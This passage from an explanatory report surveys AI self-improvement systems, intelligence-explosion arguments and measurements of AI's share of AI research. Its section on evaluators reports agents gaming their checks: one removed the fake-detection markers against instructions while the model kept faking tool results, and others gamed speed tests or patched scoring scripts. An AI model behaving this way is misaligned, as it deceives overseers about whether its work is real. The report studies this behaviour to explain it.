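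The program became better at improving programs, but Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can do better on these tasks without being better at optimising itself. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, scores fell over repeated rounds. The researchers also did not consider this full recursive self-improvement, because the underlying model, GPT-4, never changed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applied self-rewriting to a whole coding agent. It started with a simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent examined the logs of its own failures, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The system tested the result on coding problems and archived it if it could still edit code. The archive deliberately kept mediocre agents, some of which led to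 better ones.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the full-benchmark score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ordinary good engineering, such as letting agents view part of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a problem before using a model to pick the best. The changes also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score rose from 19% to 59.5%.

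One of the baselines helps show whether the agents became better at improving agents. In it, the original agent made all the modifications. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off, while the self-modifying version kept improving. This suggests that the later agents were better at modifying agents. The comparison isn't clean, because the two runs were soon modifying different programs. The result also depends on the fact that editing an agent is itself a coding task; an agent that got better at writing poetry would not become better at editing its own code.

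AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini language models to improve algorithms, including one used in training Gemini itself. The models propose edits to an algorithm, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and a database supplies good and varied versions for further editing. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks for Google's chips. DeepMind reported that this sped up the operation by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

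This is only barely a loop of self-improvement, because AlphaEvolve got better results on a task that happened to be part of building its successor. A 1% saving makes the next Gemini slightly cheaper to train but no better at finding further savings. People also chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and put the result into use.

### AIDE²

Weco AI announced AIDE² on 14 July 2026. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reported that the program had beaten two years of expert hand-tuning in eight days. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account, supports a more limited version of that claim.

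AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for a given task, such as training a model to higher accuracy, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system grades each rewrite by the research agent's average score across three kinds of AI research task, on data the agent never sees, and keeps the rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't get a better grade simply by spending more.

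In eight days without human intervention, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two other complete runs kept two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the final agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's own agent |
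|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Machine-learning research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The improvement over the starting agent looks real, but the comparison with Weco's own agent is less impressive. On the two machine-learning benchmarks, the differences are no bigger than expected from noise, and the weather result comes from three runs on one task. The contest result is decisive, but Weco's agent did no better there than the stripped-down starting agent.

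The most useful changes were to search and memory. The starting agent always refined its best solution so far, whereas the final one divided its effort among five strategies. The final agent also read a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the whole history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. An added rule against choosing solutions that had scored well by luck changed no choices in the held-out tests.

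AIDE² is less recursive than its name suggests, because the agent doing the rewriting never changed. That agent was Weco's own, and it ran on a stronger model than the agent it was rewriting. In the eight-day run, each accepted version only became the next version to be rewritten, although Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) says that it took over as the researcher for the next round.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the improver separately, in what they call an ignition test. They put an agent from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with Weco's agent. Each ran three times for 50 steps, starting from the same code. The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for Weco's. The discovered agent seemed to reach that level in about half as many steps, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.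 AIDE² therefore produced a better research agent, but the test did not show that this agent was a better improver than the one that made it.

### Evidence of better improvers

The agents that score highest are not necessarily the best at improving themselves. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits Wang and colleagues, who built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, with identifying this mismatch. Their system judges an agent by the combined performance of its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure as an approximation of the Gödel machine, which would also judge a change by what it leads to.

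The clearest positive result is in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, human-written procedure turned logs of failures into instructions for the next change. In the *Hyperagents* system, the agent can edit that procedure too. The agents added a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment very close to the direct test, and their system passed. They let agents develop on two kinds of task, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then moved them to an unrelated one, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The transferred agents were good at producing better graders. When the experimenters separated the part that solves tasks from the part that modifies agents, the modifying part accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

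It passed in a small setting, though, where the language models were frozen and people fixed the tasks and the method of evaluation. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., September 2026) surveys the field and reaches a similar conclusion about the rest of it. Some systems have improved the way they produce later updates, in limited settings, but no one has shown improvement that reliably accelerates. An improver can get better once or twice and then stop, much as the compiler did.

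Most of these systems also change only the software around the language model. That software can greatly affect performance. The cheap model Gemini 3 Flash scored higher on the programming contests with AIDE²'s final agent than the much stronger Claude Fable 5 did with the starting agent. On the machine-learning competitions, however, the final agent made no clear difference to Fable 5's results. Huxiu's November article describes an experiment called Self-Rewriting, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited those weights directly. It gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems and improved for eight rounds in a row, but smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

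### Why the evaluator is the weak point

Each loop selects for whatever raises the score, and there are often easier ways to do that than becoming more capable. In an early example, one of EURISKO's heuristics rose to nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Lenat eventually had to prevent the heuristics from modifying a small core of the code.

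The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers used it to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes made up test results instead of running the tests. The software inserted markers whenever the model used a tool, and markers in the model's own text showed that it was faking tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and the model continued to fake results. The code that checked for faking was hidden from the agents, which cheated more often when they could see it.

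AIDE²'s private grades seem to have reduced gaming. Srikanth and colleagues asked its agents to speed up small routines for graphics processors, then checked whether the gains survived when the routines ran inside a real training program. By their measure, the starting agent gamed the speed test in 55% of cases and the final agent in 32%, though the selection process had never directly rewarded this drop. That is still a high rate, and the final agent had also altered part of its own evaluation by patching a scoring script that gave up on every test case if a single one failed. The repair was sensible, but it may have contributed to the rise in the agent's grade.

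Scores can mislead even without cheating. If all 99 rewrites were as good as the original and the grades contained random error, the best rewrite would appear to be about two and a half standard deviations better. If the system accepted it, every later rewrite would start from a false improvement. The held-out benchmarks are therefore better evidence for AIDE² than the rise in its own grade.

More testing reduces the noise, but testing is already the main expense. Huxiu's November article cites an analysis in which verification accounts for 75% to 94% of the cost of such systems. The article also describes ELITE, a system from the same month that doesn't score candidates on tasks during the loop. Instead, it compares the code of several modified agents and combines the changes that seem compatible. ELITE raised a coding agent's score on the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6%,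 though people still needed the benchmark to find out that it had worked. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% in the same comparison but took nearly nine times as long.

Keeping the evaluator out of the program's reach prevents the crudest cheating, but it also limits the program to getting better at whatever its designers chose to measure. The ability to improve programs is especially hard to measure, because an improver must complete a series of rewrites before anyone can judge it, whereas a coding agent can be scored after solving one problem. Weco's ignition test used 300 steps of rewriting and grading to produce six final grades, which were too few to settle the question.

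## The argument that self-improvement would run away

Nobody has yet built a program whose self-improvement keeps accelerating. The argument that someone will eventually build one goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". In his better-known 1965 version, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

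### Good's premises

Good fitted the argument into two sentences. Spelled out, it has six steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. If people designed it, it can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine can design a better one still, and so on at each new level.
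6. So machine intelligence grows explosively and leaves people far behind.

The first four steps are fairly safe, provided that better designs exist. The argument depends mostly on step 5, which assumes that designing a better machine remains feasible however good the current one is. But a more capable designer also faces a harder task, because its predecessors have already made the easier improvements.

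Step 6 does not follow even if step 5 is true. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on without end. Every machine improves on the last, yet none is more than 22% better than the first. Each step could also take longer than the last. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink too quickly or take too long to arrive.

### Chalmers's version

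The philosopher David Chalmers published a stricter version of the argument in 2010. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as people, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, in each case "absent defeaters".

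A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. A war could destroy the laboratories, governments could ban the research, or the machines might not be motivated to build successors. The qualification makes the argument easier to defend but less useful as a forecast, since Chalmers would not have been wrong if a ban held for a century and no explosion happened.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level minds but isn't extendible, since parents can't adjust the process to produce more intelligent children. Training language models has been extendible so far, because developers have repeatedly got better models by using more computing power and better algorithms.

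Chalmers used mathematical induction for the step to AI++. As Yampolskiy summarises the argument, if one system can produce a slightly more capable system, and each successor can do the same, the sequence eventually reaches superintelligence. Chalmers added a "proportionality thesis" to rule out shrinking gains. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes a later wording of it, in which an increase of δ in systems' intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

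This thesis states Good's fifth step in quantitative terms. If the thesis is true, a 10% gain leads to another 10% gain rather than to 5%. But Chalmers assumed it without deriving it from anything more basic. He also said that the abilities people manage to amplify might not include the ability to design better software.

### Growth equations

An equation makes it easier to see what happens when the gains shrink, hold steady or grow:

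dI/dt = c × I^r

I is the system's capability, dI/dt is how fast it is growing, and c sets the initial pace. The exponent r is the return on intelligence reinvested in research. When capability doubles, dI/dt rises by a factor of 2^r. At r = 1, the system then improves twice as fast. At r = 0.5, it improves only about 1.4 times as fast, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. At r = 1.5, it improves about 2.8 times as fast.

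Suppose that I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year, so that capability initially grows by 10% a year whatever the value of r:

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. With r = 0.5, the doublings get longer, with the first taking 8.3 years and the second 11.7. Capability still grows forever, and economists who describe such growth as "fizzling out" mean that its percentage rate falls.

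The proportionality thesis corresponds to r = 1 if each generation of machines takes equally long to build. If more capable designers also work faster, r is above 1.

A machine made of finite matter cannot have infinite capability, so something must slow the growth in the last column before year 20. The equation also treats improvement as continuous, although someone has to design, build and test each new system before it can contribute. If a new system arrives only once a year, the same numbers with r = 1.5 give a capability of 3.4 at year 10 and about 53 at year 20.

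Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves a general version of this. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". If the generation time has a minimum above zero, capability cannot become infinite by a finite date, however large the improvement on each trip. Capability can become infinite by then only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which Ord thinks is very unlikely.

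This offers little comfort to anyone worried about an explosion. In the example with yearly steps, capability reaches nearly 6,000 by year 25. Ord suggests that progress might speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into very fast exponential growth once the generation time stops falling, and then level off. Even a tenfold speed-up with no runaway would produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

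The value of r also depends on how one measures capability. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic, and the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. A system with r = 1 on one scale can have r = 0 on another, so an estimate of r means little without a specified scale. Most economists avoid the problem by measuring software efficiency, which has natural units, but Ord points out that they are then modelling an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence.

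### Solomonoff, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published an early model of this kind in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years and that AI systems take over the research that keeps it doubling. After the first doubling, they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. In the equation, r is 2, because speed already grew in proportion to itself, and its growth is now also proportional to how fast the researchers think.

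Solomonoff's example shows how the generation time could shrink, but it omits, among other things, that chip research has needed more and more people and money to keep up its pace, and that a new chip factory takes a long time to build however fast its designers think. According to Ord, Ray Kurzweil preferred a formula in which growth is proportional to I × log I. Growth under this formula is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, and Kurzweil found it hard to explain how a finite world could hold infinite knowledge.

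In Nick Bostrom's 2014 formula, the rate at which intelligence grows equals "optimisation power", the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If the system supplies all the effort, optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. Constant recalcitrance then gives r = 1. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to the square root of I, r is 0.5, and if it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of I, r is 1.5. The formula is useful because it separates the designer's ability from the difficulty of the task, whereas r combines them. It also allows for human effort, which makes up most of the optimisation power while the AI is weak.

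Yudkowsky's paper asks what the returns are on "cognitive reinvestment", and illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. The key number, k, is roughly how many new neutrons each neutron leads to. At k = 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. Without that delay, the same k would have doubled it every tenth of a second. The time around the loop therefore mattered as much as the return, as in Ord's analysis. (k is not the same as r, since a reactor with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, which is r = 1.)

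Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. In a "fizzle", each further gain in performance needs exponentially more computing, and reinvestment soon stops being worthwhile. In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the economy's ordinary exponential growth. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a long debate on the subject. In an "explosion", one system improves itself far too fast for the rest of the world to keep up.

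Yudkowsky's evidence for an intelligence explosion includes human evolution. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains were not becoming exponentially harder to find. Yudkowsky admits that this argument is heavily simplified. It counts against self-improvement stalling below human level, but is much weaker evidence about what happens above that level.

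### Ideas get harder to find

In fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that this would happen in AI too. Their reply is that the supply of researchers would also grow. They use a standard economic model:

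dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra progress comes from adding researchers. Today E consists largely of people, whose number grows slowly. If AI did all the research, software that was twice as efficient would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E would grow in proportion to A. Substituting A for E gives an exponent of 1 + λ − β, which plays the part of r in the earlier equation. It is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, or in other words whenever λ/β is above 1. (Confusingly, many papers use the letter r for λ/β.)

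This labour force could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a day, so the chips could do the daily work of some 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that models with expert ability would cost no more to run than current ones, and that millions of them could find useful work at the same time.

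So Good's argument could still be right even though ideas get harder to find, but its fifth step depends on whether λ is larger than β, which is an empirical question.

### Experiments need chips and time

AI researchers test most of their ideas by running experiments, which require chips. If the number of researchers rose a thousandfold and the supply of chips stayed the same, most researchers would be waiting to use them. How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments.

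In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour and computing power can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one of their models the two replace each other easily, but in the other, which allows for the growing size of frontier AI models, they hardly do so at all. The data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest AI models. More efficient software would not remove the bottleneck, because it would reduce the computing power needed for the experiments and for the largest models by the same proportion.

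Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow like this. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments can mislead researchers about what works at large scale, but also that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones.

Even a real computing bottleneck may allow a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case in which labour and computing power are poor substitutes for each other. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. That rules out a runaway, but a year's worth of progress would still take only about 12 days.

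AI may also help with only some parts of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need almost no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Good's intelligence explosion would stop there unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

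AI progress might accelerate only in tasks whose results can be checked quickly and automatically. AI agents can change training code, run it and see whether the result is better, whereas a new drug has to go through slow trials. AI could then improve much more at AI research than at medicine, and Good's conclusion would hold for only some intellectual activities.

Besides a shortage of chips, the time needed for training could slow self-improvement. A large training run can take three months or more, however clever the people or programs that planned it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could keep shortening them. Developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one. These are good reasons to expect the time between model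 generations to fall, but they don't show that it could fall without limit.

### Starting level and ultimate limits

Good's argument starts with a machine far above human level. It is less clear that a human-level machine would be enough for runaway self-improvement. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, discusses the "bootstrap fallacy", critics' label for the idea of a machine that improves itself without bound. Decades of learning programs, including EURISKO, had stopped making progress. Hall adds that chimpanzees can learn a good deal but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. People might have a similar but higher limit.

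Hall himself answers by looking at science as a whole. Individual scientists forget things, get stuck in their ways and die, but the scientific community has gone on learning with no upper bound in sight. Anyone who could build one machine at human level could build many and have them work together as scientists do. This argument is persuasive about whether progress could continue but less so about whether it would accelerate, because science has kept up its pace partly by employing more and more people.

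Hall expected any takeoff to be fairly slow, partly because he thought early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That prediction has held up poorly, since language models became very good at programming but remained weak at physical work.

Yampolskiy collects objections based on the limits of computation. Physics restricts how fast any computer can run and how much it can store. Some problems have a best possible answer, so a program that plays perfect checkers cannot get any better at it. Other problems cannot be solved by any amount of intelligence. Because of these limits, growth must eventually end, though not necessarily soon. In the example with r = 1.5, capability passes 1,000 about eight months before it would become infinite, and a system that stopped improving at that level would still be far more capable than people.

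Ord points out that an intelligence explosion might also stall at the limits of neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data, well short of the limits set by physics.

Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. He argues that if a program can rewrite itself into one that solves a harder problem, the rewriting counts as part of its solution, so the original program could already solve the problem. But the same reasoning implies that a programmer who writes a chess program that beats her was already as good at chess as the program, which is false.

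His worry about self-understanding is more serious. A squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain, and a system might grow more complex faster than it gets better at understanding itself. That would be a grave problem for a seed AI that had to understand its own design. It matters less for developers who train neural networks, because they have made great progress without understanding what the networks learn.

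### Estimates for AI software research

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, reviewed the evidence in 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that returns to software research may be high enough for growth of the r > 1 kind, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Newer estimates have not settled the matter. In each row below, the feedback loop sustains an acceleration if the value is above 1:

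| Data | What the value describes | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers in three fields of AI | λ/β, if AI did all the research | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing, 2022–2025 | The same | About 0.96 |
| Both of the above | The same, with computing power fixed | About 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Reported gains in researchers' productivity | The whole loop as it works today | About 0.6 |

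The first three rows come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They first used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort, and compared its growth with the growth of software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields extend well below 1, one of them to 0.38.

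Paper counts leave out ideas borrowed from other fields. Modern language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique that draws heavily on computer vision research. So Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI. Its computing budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. If computing power is weighted at two-thirds, in line with its share of spending, the ratio of output growth to input growth is about 0.96.

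Those figures come from a period when computing power was growing very quickly. In a software-only explosion, computing power would stay roughly fixed and only labour would grow. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, the returns fall to a third of their estimated value, which Ho and Whitfill note puts all their estimates below 1. This adjustment is a guess about how easily labour replaces computing power, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine.

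Chan and colleagues use the paper-based figures without this adjustment, which makes their result an optimistic case for acceleration. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the exponent is 1.39. Software efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

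The value of λ looks suspicious. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6. Perhaps some of the progress attributed to researchers came from more chips, a bias that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. If λ were 1 and the ratio λ/β stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. Correcting the bias might lower the ratio too. But the estimates also largely leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including those could raise the ratio.

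Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration while people still do much of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They put the return to research effort, the same quantity as λ/β, at about 1. Tripling software efficiency raises the index by about 7 points. At these values, each additional point must make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to last. They estimate from AI companies' reports about their engineers that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, though the effect seems to be growing.

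This doesn't contradict the higher figures in the table, because those describe a future in which AI does all the research. A loop can be too weak to sustain itself now and become strong enough as AI takes over more of the work. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's co-authors wrote that the evidence for the bottlenecks was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

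The 15% threshold also depends heavily on how fast software efficiency is growing. It is based on a threefold increase each year, but the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. With everything else unchanged, a tenfold increase would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. A 2.5-fold increase would raise the threshold to about 18%.

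Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. AI companies do not publish how much of their research budget they spend on running AI systems as researchers, so outsiders cannot work out how fast research effort is growing.

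## How much AI now contributes to building AI

Much of the public evidence on AI R&D automation comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It has published figures for how much of its work Claude does, results from tests of research skill, and a staff survey. In 2026 it also let outside evaluators examine its internal data. None of this evidence directly measures how much faster AI makes AI research, and some of it has little to do with speed.

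### Claude's share of the work

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote only a few percent of the code merged into the company's codebase before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80%. The amount of code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024 but was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026.

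Claude's true share of Anthropic's code is probably well above 80%. Engineers now produce eight times as much code as they did before they had any AI help, so if the other 20% were handwritten, they would be typing 1.6 times as much as before. That is hard to believe when one employee reports having written no code for about five months. Anthropic says the remainder includes auto-generated files and lines that its tracking misses. Its leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

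The share of code that AI writes can overstate how much it speeds up the work. Suppose an engineer spends half the day coding and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If Claude did all the coding instantly, it would have written 100% of the code, but the engineer's output would at most double. If checking Claude's code took as long as writing it used to, there would be no gain. Anthropic says the eightfold growth in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that human review has become a new bottleneck.

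Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to it for that long, so the benefit was fewer errors rather than four years of saved labour.

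In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader set of statistics, covering how much of AI R&D the AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. The figure that drew the most attention was that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Leading work is a stronger claim than writing code, and the much lower percentage shows how much the two measures can differ. But the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much time it saves, which would be little if it mostly leads the parts that never took people long.

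### From more code to more research

In July 2026 Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. His simplest model is a standard one in economics:

U = M^β

M is the growth in code output, β is the share of a researcher's time spent coding before AI, and U is the growth in the researcher's total output. The model assumes AI helps only with code. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

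The answer might be expected to depend on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else, such as thinking and discussion. Kwa varied this and found that it hardly matters:

| How well code substitutes for other work | Implied speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Moderately | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Well | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

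How large a coding speed-up is needed to explain why researchers produce eight times as much code depends on how well code substitutes for other work. The speed-up must be huge if code is a poor substitute, because researchers will move their time to other work, but it can be modest if code is a good substitute, because they will spend most of the day coding. The two effects almost cancel out.

The model is weakest where it assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, since AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a 2025 METR trial, developers who were allowed to use AI added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task. Adjusting for this with Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold growth to 4.4-fold. With that adjustment, the researcher's gain is only about 1.8 to 2.1 in a version of the model where AI helps most with low-stakes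 code.

People also write things they barely need. METR staff, for example, have had AI redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. They may also spend more time coding than is useful because it has become fun. Allowing for all this, Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 per researcher, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

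When researchers become more productive, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that, with computing power held fixed, the overall speed-up is the labour gain raised to the power 0.55. By this rule, a labour gain of 2.8 gives an overall speed-up of about 1.8, and doubling the pace of progress would take a labour gain of about 3.5.

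### Tests of research skill

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up some code that trains a small AI, without changing what the code computes. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't show how much faster a real training run could get. The comparison with people on the same code is more informative, and Claude clearly did better, although people chose the goal and the measure of success.

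Anthropic gave Claude more freedom in a project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap could be closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which matters here because a discovery has to work at full scale to help build the next model.

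Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

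Anthropic deliberately selected moments at which the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% does not show that the model has better judgement than a researcher. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is still meaningful, since the same selection applied to both models.

In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern usually carries out a project that someone else has chosen. By that standard, the tests above suggest that Claude was already close to intern level in spring 2026. A researcher must also decide which projects are worth doing, which is harder.

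### Time horizons

METR's time horizon puts many different tasks, mostly in software, on one scale of difficulty, based on how long they take skilled people. Models attempt the same tasks and succeed less often as the tasks get longer, so METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A horizon of 27 hours means the model completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. It doesn't mean that the model runs for 27 hours, or that anyone could rely on it for such tasks.

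METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on a later update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, which means growth of about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The tasks then became too easy, so METR could say only that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the tasks could measure.

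In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that horizons doubled about every 3.6 months and reached up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If the trend continued for roughly ten more months, models would reach tasks that take people a working month.

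The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. Developers can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct results, which is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes months to show. METR also tested tasks that depend more on judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so their performance on these tasks appears to be lagging rather than stuck at a fixed limit.

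Time horizons are good evidence of what models can do in controlled tests, and they can be used to compare models released years apart. But a company could gain little from a model with a very long horizon if its staff spent their time reviewing the model's work or waiting for computing power.

### Surveys and trials of productivity

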